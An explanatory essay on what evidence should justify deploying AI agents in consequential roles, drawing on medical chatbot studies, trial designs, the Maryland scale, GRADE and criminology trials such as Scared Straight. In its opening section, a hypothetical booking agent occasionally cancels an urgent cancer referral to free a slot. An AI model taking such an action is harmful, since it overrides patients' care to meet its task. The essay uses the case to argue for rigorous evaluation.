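# What standard of evidence should be required before deploying AI agents in consequential roles

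## What a standard of evidence is, and when an AI agent has to meet one

A standard of evidence is a rule about how strong the evidence must be before someone may make a decision. Criminal courts have a stricter standard than civil courts, and medicines regulators have standards that run to many pages. Each standard comes with a burden of proof, which determines who has to produce the evidence and what happens if nobody does. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden, so it loses if it produces no evidence.

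Companies and public bodies can now give an AI agent a job that a person does, such as screening job applicants, checking benefit claims or, in Utah, renewing prescriptions. An AI agent is, roughly, an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and takes actions itself, with limited human involvement. Such rules are patchy for the decision to use one. An organisation that does so presumably believes it will help, and the question is what it should have to show first.

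### Three claims that people run together

"It works" may mean that the system can do the task (capability), that it does no serious damage while doing it (absence of danger), or that people are better off with the system in the job than they otherwise would be (benefit).

An AI agent can be capable, safe or beneficial without being all three. Say a hospital lets an agent phone patients and book their follow-up appointments, which its clerks do now. The agent may book the right slot in 99 calls out of 100 and harm nobody, yet patients may attend no more often than when clerks called them. It would then be capable and harmless but of no benefit to patients. It might save money, but that is a different benefit, and the hospital should say which one it is claiming. If attendance does rise, but once in a few thousand calls the agent cancels an urgent cancer referral to free up a slot, the system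 is dangerous even though patients gain on average. And an agent that botches one call in five could well raise attendance at a hospital where nobody had been calling patients at all.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the gap between what models can do and how much they help the people using them. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Given the scenarios directly, three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the UK public either to consult one of the models or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search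 or their own knowledge. People using a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

The researchers used the transcripts to find where the correct answers were lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely. Users then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. Exam scores predicted these failures poorly. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on matching questions from a medical licensing benchmark while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

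This result is limited because the models date from 2024, the participants were only imagining an illness, and a chatbot that gives advice is not an agent that acts. Newer models may lose less performance in conversation, though one of the weaknesses seems to persist. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested 11 models on what a patient should do next at each point in a dialogue. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of the models' outputs did so, even with prompting. CARE-Bench is also a benchmark, so it does not measure what happens to patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues more generally that real patients are often vague or mistaken about what is wrong, so anyone who uses scores from neatly written cases to support deployment is making a claim about a stage of the consultation that the benchmark left out.

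Showing that a system is not dangerous requires its own kind of test. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a red-teaming exercise, in which testers look for failures. Draelos and colleagues had physicians lead an assessment of 888 answers that four public chatbots gave to 222 patient questions. They classed between 5% and 13% as unsafe, depending on the chatbot. This is good evidence that the danger exists, but it does not establish how often unsafe answers come up in ordinary use, or whether the people asking would have fared better with a search engine.

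### Who acts and who checks

Researchers do not agree on what an AI agent is. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies differ. OpenAI's definition emphasises doing tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's emphasises a language model directing its own process and use of tools. For questions of evidence, the most important difference is how much a person still does, which the deploying organisation can choose. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. An organisation can require a very capable agent to ask before every step or let a weak one run unattended. They define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Three broader categories are enough here: agents that advise, agents that act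 once a person approves, and agents that act alone.

A consequential role is one in which an error can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, income, rights or safety. The comparator is whatever the organisation measures the deployment against, such as current staff, staff with other tools, or no service.

A system that only advises is barely an agent in the sense used here, since it takes no action of its own. The person it advises holds the consequential role, and the fair comparator is that same person without the advice, or with a search engine, as in the study by Bean and colleagues. When the system acts after a person approves, the two share the role, and the test should compare the pair with a member of staff working without the agent. This applies only if the approver actually reviews the actions. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping", and a clerk who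 has to approve 400 bookings a day will probably not read many of them. An agent whose approver has stopped reading is in practice acting alone, so it holds the role itself. The comparator is then the staff who used to do the job or, where nobody did it, no service at all.

US federal policy draws a similar line. OMB, the White House budget office, directs agencies to follow minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, from OPM, the government's personnel office, explains that a use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. OPM thinks the output generally does not count as a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and evaluates the reasoning before adopting the result. But human oversight does not by itself exempt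 a use, OPM adds, so cursory approval should not be enough.

Evidence gathered under one of these arrangements does not carry over to another. Mukundan and colleagues note that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that it tested. The clinicians may have been catching the model's mistakes, so the result does not justify removing them. An organisation also cannot assume that adding a person improves performance. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and did worse in both cases than the AI alone.

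### The missing comparison

The benefit of an intervention to a person is the difference between their outcome with it and their outcome without it, which statisticians write as Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these outcomes ever happens, and evaluators call the other the counterfactual. The hospital can see whether a patient attended after the agent rang, but not whether the same patient would have attended that week if a clerk had called instead. More detailed logs of the agent's calls would not show this, so the hospital has to estimate it from other people or other times.

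The simplest way to estimate what would have happened without the agent is to use results from before it was deployed. Say patients missed 12% of appointments in spring, when clerks phoned them, and 9% in autumn, when the agent did. The drop of three percentage points may not all be due to the agent, because the holidays also ended, the weather changed, and perhaps the car park reopened. The UK Government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* treats this sort of design as a weak estimate of the counterfactual. There are exceptions, though few agent deployments are simple enough to qualify. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, gives one: if a project supplies water to a village and households then spend less time fetching it, the cause is clear without a second village for comparison.

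In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the intervention. Here, the hospital assigns each patient to the agent or a clerk by tossing a coin. With enough patients, the two groups will be much alike in age, illness and distance from the hospital, and in things nobody recorded. The clerks' patients can then stand in for the missing Y(0) of the agent's patients, and the difference in attendance between the groups estimates the agent's average effect, with some chance error. The UK Government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* says that AI is well suited to randomised trials because evaluators can often control who has access to a digital system and when.

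A quasi-experiment also has a comparison group, but it isn't chosen at random. For example, the hospital may have already switched every patient to the agent while a sister hospital kept its clerks. Missed appointments at the sister hospital fell from 13% to 11% over the same months. The difference-in-differences method subtracts that change from the first hospital's, giving (9 − 12) − (11 − 13) = −1, so the estimated effect of the agent is a drop of one percentage point. This estimate is right only if missed appointments would have changed by the same amount at both hospitals without the agent, which nobody can fully check.

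A single study can mislead by chance, and a hospital or its supplier can always cite whichever study had a good result. A systematic review guards against this because the reviewers search for all studies on a question by a stated method, judge their quality and combine the results. A review needs existing studies, though, and in 2025 the UK Government noted that evaluators had so far carried out few impact evaluations of AI. The UK Government also estimates that a review takes six months or more, which is long enough for a supplier to replace the model.

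Evaluators judge any such study on its internal and external validity. Internal validity is how well the study rules out explanations for its result other than the intervention. If the clerks knew which patients the coin had given to the agent, and quietly rang those patients as well, the hospital's trial would have poor internal validity. External validity is how far a result holds for other people, places, times or versions of the system. Even a flawless trial on adults at one hospital in March is weak evidence about a children's hospital, or about the new model that arrives in June. Improving internal validity can reduce external validity, because the rigid protocol that makes a trial trustworthy can also make it unlike ordinary practice. Poor external validity may be the worse problem for agents. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some faults, such as reliance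 on outdated information, may appear only in real-world use.

### Why accuracy does not settle it

Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal threshold, such as 99% accuracy, and their hiring example shows one reason. An employer has a model that predicts well which employees will stay for a year, and proposes to reject low scorers automatically. Managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Even if the forecast is accurate, that doesn't show that the model measures diligence, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. It also doesn't show that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment, which is a claim about the effect of a policy and needs its own comparison. The employer has also seen outcomes only for the people it hired.

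The same score can also have very different consequences in different jobs. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases. If it books medical appointments, 100 patients get the wrong slot, and a phone call will fix most of those errors. If it decides whose benefits to stop, 100 households lose their income, and some will miss their rent before anyone notices the mistake.

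That contrast is partly about severity and partly about reversibility, and an organisation cannot make an action reversible by adding a supervisor. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, determined by what the tool does and what it would take to undo it. An eviction, for example, is no easier to undo because someone signed off on it. The UK Government applies similar reasoning to sample sizes, asking for more statistical power (a better chance of detecting a real effect) where an intervention makes irreversible changes or carries a known risk of harm.

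The alternatives to the agent matter just as much. Over 10,000 cases, an agent that is right 99% of the time makes 100 errors. That is 200 fewer than clerks who are right 97% of the time, but 80 more than clerks who are right 99.8% of the time. If there are no clerks, the comparison is with people who get no service. An evaluator who puts numbers on the stakes, the reversibility and the alternatives can calculate a threshold for a particular role.

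The burden of proof determines what happens while evidence is lacking. Mukundan and colleagues place it on the institution that wants to rely on the system, because the person affected may be unable to disprove the system's conclusion. Failing to meet the burden need not lead to a ban. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026), on industrial AI, sets a default response for each state of the evidence. If the benefit is stable within a declared scope, the organisation proceeds to monitored testing or a phased deployment. If the benefit appears only under identifiable conditions, the organisation restricts the system to those conditions and keeps the old method as a fallback. If the evidence is thin or conflicting, it collects more, redesigns the system or defers the decision.

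Delaying deployment can also do harm. At the hospital where nobody calls patients, a year spent waiting for a trial is another year of missed appointments. That is a reasonable argument for running a quick, cheap trial, and perhaps for accepting weaker evidence at that hospital, but a weak one for shifting the burden of proof onto patients, who can't see the call logs or run a trial themselves.

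## How criminology grades the strength of a study

In 1996 the US Congress ordered an independent review of the crime prevention programmes that the Department of Justice helped fund. A team at the University of Maryland gathered more than 500 evaluations of very uneven quality. To decide how much weight each deserved, the team created the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues introduced in *Preventing Crime* (1997). The scale rates only internal validity, from 1 (weakest) to 5 (strongest).

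### The five levels

In a 1998 summary of the report, Sherman and colleagues list four rival explanations that a study may have to rule out. In a study of security cameras in car parks, for example, owners may install cameras because theft is already common there, so that crime causes the programme (causal direction). Thefts may fall because new cars have better locks (history), or because the police happened to jail the three people doing most of the stealing (chance factors). Owners who pay for cameras may also be more likely to hire guards (selection bias).

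Each level rules out one more of these explanations than the level below it.

| Level | Design | Example | Newly ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correlation at a single point in time | Car parks with cameras had fewer thefts last month than car parks without | Nothing |
| 2 | Before and after, or a comparison group that may not be comparable | Thefts at one car park fell after the cameras went up | Causal direction |
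| 3 | Before and after, with a comparable unit that lacks the programme | Thefts fell there, but not at a similar car park without cameras | History |
| 4 | Many units with and without the programme, controlling for other factors | Thefts fell more at 20 car parks with cameras than at 20 without, after adjusting for size and location | Chance factors |
| 5 | Random assignment | A lottery decides which 20 of 40 car parks get cameras | Selection bias |

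Moving from level 2 to level 3 can change a study's conclusion. Gill and Spriggs (2005) aimed for level 3 in their evaluation of CCTV, so they measured crime before and after installation in both a target area and a control area. The POP Center, which publishes guidance for police, gives figures for two English housing estates that show why the control area matters. On one estate, crime fell by 10% after the cameras were installed but rose by 21% in the control area, so a simple before-and-after study would have missed most of the apparent benefit. On the other, crime rose by 2%, which would look like failure without the 5% rise in the control area. Neither result rules out the possibility that a chance arrest or two, rather than the cameras, made the difference.

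As well as a study's design, Sherman and colleagues took account of statistical power and measurement error, such as people dropping out of the study, so a randomised trial that loses half its participants should not get the top rating.

The same scale applies to the hospital in the previous section. Missed appointments fell from 12% to 9% after the booking agent arrived, which is level 2 evidence. The comparison with the sister hospital is level 3 if the two hospitals are similar, and the coin-toss experiment is level 5. The agent's benchmark score has no level on this scale.

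Sherman and colleagues classed a programme as working if at least two level 3 evaluations, with tests of statistical significance, found it effective and most of the remaining evidence agreed. They required the same amount of evidence to class a programme as not working. They called a programme "promising" if one level 3 evaluation was favourable and most of the other evidence agreed, and classed everything else as unknown. They considered requiring two level 5 studies, but that would have left them with very little to tell Congress. They had to report within six months, and their threshold was a compromise between certainty and usefulness. It is reasonable for a provisional list, but it doesn't follow that two level 3 studies are enough for a decision that could lead to someone losing their home.

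They also generally excluded evaluations that did not measure crime or risk factors for it. Many federally funded evaluations, perhaps most, were "process" evaluations, which describe what a programme did. The equivalent for an AI agent is a report on how many calls it handled.

### Weaker studies report more success

In *Does Research Design Affect Study Outcomes in Criminal Justice?*, Weisburd, Lum and Petrosino (2001) used 308 studies from the Maryland review to test whether weak and strong studies report success about equally often. They scored each study by its investigators' own conclusion, giving it 1 if the programme succeeded, 0 if it made no difference and −1 if it made the problem worse.

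| Maryland level | Success | No difference | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| 3 | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| 4 | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| 5 | 37% | 48% | 15% |

(The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.)

The mean score falls from 0.80 at level 1 to 0.22 at level 5. The success rate falls at every step, but by far the largest drop, 24 percentage points, comes between levels 4 and 5. Findings of no difference replace most of the lost successes and make up nearly half of the randomised studies. The gap between randomised studies and strong quasi-experiments was statistically significant, so good statistical adjustment did not close it.

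The backfire column may matter more for anyone deciding whether to deploy something. Investigators using the weakest design never reported harm, while those using the two strongest reported it in roughly one in six or one in five studies. Harmful programmes can continue for years on weak evidence, as Scared Straight did when it took teenagers into prisons to frighten them out of crime.

Weisburd and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that when people are not assigned to a programme at random, staff tend to pick promising cases, who would have done well anyway. The other is publication bias. A small before-and-after study that finds no effect is easy to leave unpublished, while a randomised trial that took years and a large grant will probably be published whatever the result. Both problems could easily affect pilots of AI agents. A company will naturally pilot an agent in its best-run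 office, and a supplier has little reason to publish a pilot that failed.

The study has weaknesses, though. The scores depend on the investigators' own verdicts, and investigators may differ in what they call a success. The 308 studies also range from policing to family therapy. If researchers tend to randomise in areas where programmes rarely work, the success rate would fall as designs got stronger even if every study were correct.

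Welsh, Peel and colleagues (2011), in *Research Design Influence on Study Outcomes in Crime and Justice*, partly addressed the point about mixed topics by looking at one type of intervention. Across 136 evaluations of surveillance in public places, stronger designs were again associated with less favourable results. The rank correlation (Tau-b, where 0 means no association and −1 a perfect inverse one) was −0.175 (p = 0.029). Welsh and colleagues call that moderate, though it is fairly weak. They also call their work a partial replication, since all the studies compared places and none was randomised. It therefore supports the downward slope across the weaker designs but can't confirm the big drop at level 5. Researchers have since run randomised trials of cameras, according to *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, a later review.

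### What a reported success is worth

These percentages allow a rough calculation of how far to trust a favourable study. Suppose that 37% of programmes really work, which is the success rate in randomised studies, and that a level 2 study always detects a programme that works. Out of 100 programmes, 37 work, and level 2 studies report success for all of them. But level 2 studies report success for 74 programmes in total. The other 37 successes are false, so half of all reported successes are wrong:

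share of false successes = 1 − 37/74 = 50%

The same calculation gives 44% at level 3 (1 − 37/66). Someone who knows only that a programme belongs to this group should think it has a 37% chance of working, and one favourable level 2 study should raise that to 50%. The increase is small because level 2 studies would report success for 37 of the 63 programmes that don't work.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

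- **The programmes are alike at every level.** If the level 2 studies happened to cover better programmes, fewer of their successes are false. In the extreme case, none are.
- **Randomised studies get the success rate right.** Small trials miss real effects. If the trials detected only 80% of the programmes that work and never reported a false success, the true share would be about 46%, and about 38% of level 2 successes would be false.
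- **Level 2 studies never miss a programme that works.** This assumption flatters them. If they caught only 80%, there would be about 30 true successes among the 74, and 60% would be false.

So 50% is an illustration, and the true figure could be well above or below it. It also comes from twentieth-century crime prevention, and nobody has the equivalent numbers for AI agents. The same reasoning applies to harm. If 15% of programmes really backfire, as the randomised studies suggest, level 2 investigators missed at least six of every 15 harmful programmes, because they reported harm in only 9% of programmes.

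### From one study to a body of evidence

The Maryland scale grades one study at a time, whereas a systematic review covers all the eligible studies on a question. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews in health care, divides a review into ten steps in *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021). The reviewers define the question, decide which kinds of study will be eligible and plan their methods before they search for studies. They then apply the eligibility rules, collect the data, assess each study for bias, analyse the results, draw conclusions and keep the review up to date. The order matters because reviewers who set the rules after seeing the results could, even unintentionally, write rules that exclude the studies they dislike.

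Cochrane uses GRADE to judge the collected evidence from studies, as do more than 100 other organisations, including the World Health Organization. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. The NHMRC, Australia's medical research council, describes "high" as being very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.

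Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from other studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating, generally by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one, for any of five reasons:

- **Risk of bias**, for example because many participants dropped out or the people judging the results knew who had received the treatment.
- **Inconsistency**, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
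- **Indirectness**, when the studies used different people, a different comparator or a surrogate outcome (something easy to measure that stands in for the result people care about).
- **Imprecision**, when there were too few participants or events to tell a benefit from a harm.
- **Publication bias**, when unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished.

Suppose three randomised trials have tested booking agents like the hospital's. The evidence starts at high certainty. The reviewers lower it one level for indirectness because all three trials took place at specialist hospitals with expert technical staff. They lower it another level, to low, for imprecision because the combined result is compatible with both noticeably fewer and noticeably more missed appointments.

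Reviewers can also raise the rating, usually for non-randomised studies. One reason is a large effect, roughly a doubling or halving of the risk, in studies with no obvious bias that could explain it. Observational studies of bicycle helmets found that wearers had 0.31 times the odds of a head injury, which Schünemann and colleagues consider enough to raise the rating from low to moderate. The hospital's fall from 12% to 9% is a risk ratio of 0.75, which is far too small an effect to qualify. Reviewers can also raise the rating if more exposure goes with more effect (a dose-response pattern), or if the likely biases would all have hidden the effect. For example, if sicker patients got the new treatment and still did better, the treatment probably works at least as well as it seems to.

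Sometimes reviewers don't need a comparison group. People who don't have a colonoscopy almost never suffer a perforated colon, so a large, representative series of colonoscopy patients can provide high-certainty evidence of how often the procedure causes the injury. Likewise, if an agent does something harmful that clerks never do, a careful count of the cases may be enough to show the harm.

GRADE ratings apply to individual outcomes, so the same trials can receive several different ratings. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of nine studies of compression stockings on long flights, with 2,821 passengers. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots was of high certainty, with the number in low-risk passengers falling from about 10 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000. The evidence on swelling was of low certainty because the researchers had not validated their measure and knew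 who was wearing stockings. The reviewers could not estimate any effect on deaths because nobody died. An organisation that cites "trial evidence" for an AI agent should have to say which outcome it means.

### Why a programme works

Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley, in their 1997 book *Realistic Evaluation*, object to this whole way of ranking evidence. They think a programme like CCTV works through particular mechanisms, which operate only under certain conditions. Johnson, Tilley and Bowers (2015), in *Introducing EMMIE*, repeat the book's example of cameras in car parks. Cameras may lead the police to catch thieves in the act, deter thieves who fear being caught, or remind drivers to lock their cars. But they can't deter thieves who don't know about them or remind drivers who can't see them. An average effect across 40 car parks mixes places where these mechanisms operate with places where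 they don't, so the manager of another car park learns little from it, however well the researchers randomised. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright have made a related criticism of randomised trials in general.

This objection is right about what a ranking by design leaves out, but it is a poor reason to stop ranking designs. Sherman and colleagues had already conceded much of it when they wrote that there was no standard way to judge external validity, and that the only real test was to repeat the study elsewhere. A mechanism can sound convincing and fail to operate, or operate and be outweighed by another. The theory behind Scared Straight was easy to understand, yet the programme did not reduce offending. Evaluators need a sound comparison to find out whether there is any effect to explain, and they can study mechanisms inside a randomised trial, for instance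 by recording how many thieves the cameras identified. If the cameras identified none, catching thieves in the act can't be the reason that thefts fell.

Mother Jones' *The Problem With Trump Promoting "Gold Standard Science"* (2026) complains more broadly that trials, surveys and interviews answer different questions and so do not belong on a single scale of quality. That is true of research as a whole. Interviews, for example, are better than trials for finding out why clerks ignore an agent's warnings. But whether people are better off with the agent than without it is a question about cause and effect, and some designs are clearly stronger than others for answering it.

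EMMIE, Johnson and colleagues' framework, keeps the estimate of effect and adds what the realists found missing. The name stands for effect, mechanism, moderators (the conditions that change the effect), implementation and economics. The framework is mainly for rating systematic reviews, which get a score from 0 to 4 on each of the five. For mechanism, a review scores 0 if it doesn't address how the programme works and 4 if the reviewers tested a theory of how it works against data collected for that purpose. For economics, a 4 requires estimates of who bears the costs or receives the benefits. Johnson and colleagues advise against adding up the scores, since a thorough treatment of economics can't make up for a bad estimate of effect.

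The UK College of Policing publishes EMMIE ratings for police forces to use. In *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* (2015), it rates the quality of the evidence as very strong on effect and strong on mechanism, moderators and implementation, but it has no information on cost. A police force can therefore learn that cameras reduce crime overall, but not whether spending the money on something else would prevent more crime. A hospital choosing between an AI booking agent and two more clerks would have the same problem if it lacked evidence on cost.

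### Attempts to revise the scale

The Maryland scale's own creators pointed out in *Maryland Scientific Methods Scale* (Farrington, Gottfredson and colleagues, 2002) that it treats all units alike, whether they are people or whole areas. Yet randomly assigning four housing estates balances the groups far less well than randomly assigning 400 people. The creators also worried that improving the scale would make it less simple. Farrington (2003), in *Methodological Quality Standards for Evaluation Research*, nonetheless suggested developing a new scale that would cover other kinds of validity, including external validity and how fully a study describes what was done.

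In a March 2025 webinar hosted by the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, the Maryland criminologists Sarah Tahamont and Greg Midgette argued for updating the 1997 scale. The webinar was titled *Ensuring policymakers have access to strong research evidence*. Over the past 30 years, researchers have borrowed methods from economics for estimating cause and effect, and according to the Niskanen Center (2025), the scale has not kept up with these methods. Tahamont and Midgette's CVs list a $50,000 grant for a critical assessment of the scale, but no published revision as of 2026.

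One of those newer methods uses a cut-off. Say a benefits office lets an agent decide claims below £500 and leaves larger ones to staff. Claims for £495 and £505 are probably much alike, so comparing what happens to claimants just either side of the line is almost as good as assigning claims by lottery, at least for claims of about that size. This design has no obvious place in the five levels of the 1997 scale. The UK's What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth uses a slightly stricter version of the scale, which puts the design at level 4 and moves a plain before-and-after comparison from level 2 down to level 1. The stricter version is probably the better one to borrow for AI agents, because organisations often limit an agent to cases below some threshold. Anyone who cites a "level 2 study" should say which scale they mean.

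## What randomised trials in criminal justice found about well-meant programmes

In the 1970s, inmates serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison began trying to frighten teenagers out of crime, in a programme that became known as Scared Straight. Delinquent children, and others whom adults considered at risk of delinquency, visited the prison for about three hours. The inmates aggressively described life inside, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The programme fitted a common view of how to prevent crime, gave prisoners something useful to do and cost almost nothing (under a dollar per child for a version in Maryland). In 1979 a television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit, and more than 30 US jurisdictions soon copied the idea.

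The film reported a 94% success rate but gave no figures for similar teenagers who had not visited the prison. Many teenagers with a record will get through any given three months without being caught. James Finckenauer later ran a randomised trial of the New Jersey programme. After six months, 89% of the children who had not visited the prison had no new offence on record, compared with 59% of those who had.

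### Nine trials of prison visits

Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, reviewed every trial they could find that had assigned young people to a prison visit or to nothing, either at random or by a near equivalent such as alternating cases. The nine trials had 946 participants, almost all boys. They took place in eight US states and were reported between 1967 and 1992. Seven had usable data from official records on how many in each group reoffended.

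| Trial | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan tours (1967) | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11 to 12.67) |
| Illinois (1979) | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61 to 3.77) |
| Michigan JOLT (1979) | not given | not given | 1.05 (0.54 to 2.07) |
| Virginia (1981) | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44 to 2.66) |
| Texas (1981) | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57 to 3.83) |
| New Jersey (1982) | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65 to 18.02) |
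| California (1983) | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86 to 5.09) |

(The trials counted different things, such as arrests or any contact with the police, over different periods. The Texas row leaves out the boys who also had counselling.)

An odds ratio above 1 means that the visitors did worse. All seven are above 1, but only the results from New Jersey and the first Michigan trial were statistically significant on their own. The other trials were too small to distinguish a moderate harm from no effect, which is why the reviewers pooled the results.

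The reviewers also repeated the analysis without the two trials they trusted least. In New Jersey, three of the 11 agencies that referred children had not followed the random assignment, and the JOLT researchers had dropped everyone who failed to turn up. The remaining five trials gave an odds ratio of 1.68, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.58.

The odds of reoffending are the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who don't. If 25 boys in every 100 would reoffend without the visits, their odds are 25/75, or 0.33. Multiplying by 1.68 gives odds of 0.56, which means that 36 in 100 would reoffend (36/64). The visits would therefore lead 11 more boys in every 100 to reoffend. The risk rises by 44% while the odds rise by 68%, because the two increases differ substantially when an outcome is common. At the ends of the interval, 27 or 46 boys in 100 would reoffend.

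The evidence that the visits cause harm is good but not conclusive. The trials are old, and most of the reports do not explain how the researchers randomised. Some of the reviewers had also already argued that such programmes can do harm, in *Well-Meaning Programs Can Have Harmful Effects!* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Finckenauer, 2000), which drew on preliminary results from the same nine trials. Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, reached a milder conclusion from 13 studies, some of them quasi-experiments. They counted self-reported offences as well as official records, and included every follow-up instead of only the first. The average effect on delinquency was close to zero (−0.02 standard deviations, where negative means harm), although attitudes to crime improved by 0.46. Results were somewhat better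 at longer follow-ups, but the effect on delinquency was not significantly different from zero even after six months. The two reviews therefore disagree about whether the visits cause crime, but neither found that they prevent it.

Nobody knows why these prison-visit programmes fail. Tilley, in *Asking the right questions in criminal justice evaluations*, lists about a dozen possible reasons. For example, the children may have enjoyed being scared, found prison less frightening once they had seen it, or made friends with other delinquents on the trip. The trials can't tell these explanations apart, so Tilley repeats the objection he and Pawson made in *Realistic Evaluation*. Petrosino and colleagues admit that the trials did not measure the mechanism. They had suspected that harsher presentations did more damage, but the 1967 Michigan programme, which seems to have been just a tour, had one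 of the worst results.

Knowing why a programme fails matters more to someone designing a new one than to an official deciding whether to keep the old one, because the official can end it without knowing the cause. The reviewers put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to run a new version, saying they should show how it differs from the programmes in the trials and then evaluate it rigorously.

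### Grateful participants

The people involved in these programmes mostly liked them. In Illinois, all the participants, parents and teachers surveyed were in favour, but the visitors had slightly more contact with the police than the control group did. In California, visitors scored better than the control group on all eight measures of attitude, but police arrested more of the visitors. After these results came out, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme.

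The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study is a more troubling case, because its programme was kind and lasted for years. The physician Richard Clarke Cabot planned it in the 1930s for boys in two Massachusetts cities. Researchers matched the boys in pairs by traits including age, background and temperament, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor and which would get nothing from the programme. The final study had 253 pairs. The counsellors visited the boys' families about twice a month for an average of about five years, and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps.

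The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men about 30 years after the programme ended and published the results in 1978 as *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*. Two-thirds of the treated men who replied said that the programme had helped them, but the records showed that similar numbers of treated and untreated men had committed crimes, and that the treated men were more likely to have committed a second one. More of the treated men showed signs of alcoholism or serious mental illness, and those who had died had died younger. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, so chance may explain some of these differences. But in later work she found that the harm was greater among boys who had received more help, and appeared only where the family had cooperated. Under GRADE, a dose-response pattern like this is one reason to trust a result more.

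The men may have been sincere, but they could only guess how their lives would have gone without a counsellor. User satisfaction with an AI agent has the same weakness as evidence, at least when users cannot see what would have happened otherwise. Users can easily tell whether an agent was polite, but not whether a different decision would have left them healthier.

### Fifty years of results

Stevenson (2023), in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World*, argues that criminal justice programmes normally fail. Much of the evidence comes from a 2006 survey by the criminologists David Farrington and Brandon Welsh, who looked for every English-language trial from the previous fifty years that had at least 100 participants and measured offending. They found 122 trials of programmes ranging from counselling and job training to boot camps. Only 29 (24%) found a statistically significant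 benefit, and only 77 (63%) had results in the hoped-for direction, significant or not.

This is a poor record, but it doesn't mean that nothing works. If every programme had been useless, chance would have produced a significant benefit in about 2.5% of the trials, or three of them. The number of programmes that really worked depends on how good the trials were at detecting an effect:

share that work = (0.238 − 0.025) / (chance of detecting an effect − 0.025)

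If the trials detected 80% of the programmes that worked, about 27% of all the programmes worked. If they detected only 40%, which would be a very low rate, about 57% worked. Publication bias probably makes both estimates too high. Both also give small benefits the same weight as large ones, and many of the benefits were small.

Early successes often disappeared when other people tried to repeat them, as in the best-known case, the Minneapolis experiment on arrests for domestic violence. In Hawaii, a probation programme called HOPE punished each violation immediately with a short jail stay. The first randomised trial found large falls in drug use and time spent in custody, and at least 160 places adopted the approach. Trials at five further sites then found no detectable improvement. Multisystemic Therapy, which works with young offenders and their families, did well in four trials, all run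 by its inventor. A later analysis of 15 trials found a small effect, which fell close to zero after adjustment for publication bias. Meulen, Koning and colleagues (2025) also concluded in *Letting Work What Works* that the therapy appeared ineffective in the Netherlands, although the six Dutch programmes they reviewed had a small benefit overall.

Some programmes did work in more than one trial. Several trials found that summer jobs for teenagers reduced their involvement in crime, but not that the jobs raised later earnings. Hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on the few places where most crime happens, has had dozens of trials, but the size of its effect is still disputed. One review that Stevenson cites put the effect in randomised trials at about 0.11 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant. An unpublished reanalysis put it at about 0.05 and reported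 that most of the individual trials had found no effect. The evidence is less consistent on whether crime changes in nearby streets, and on what years of extra policing do to a neighbourhood. A city could reasonably use hot-spot policing on this evidence, but it shouldn't expect a large reduction in crime.

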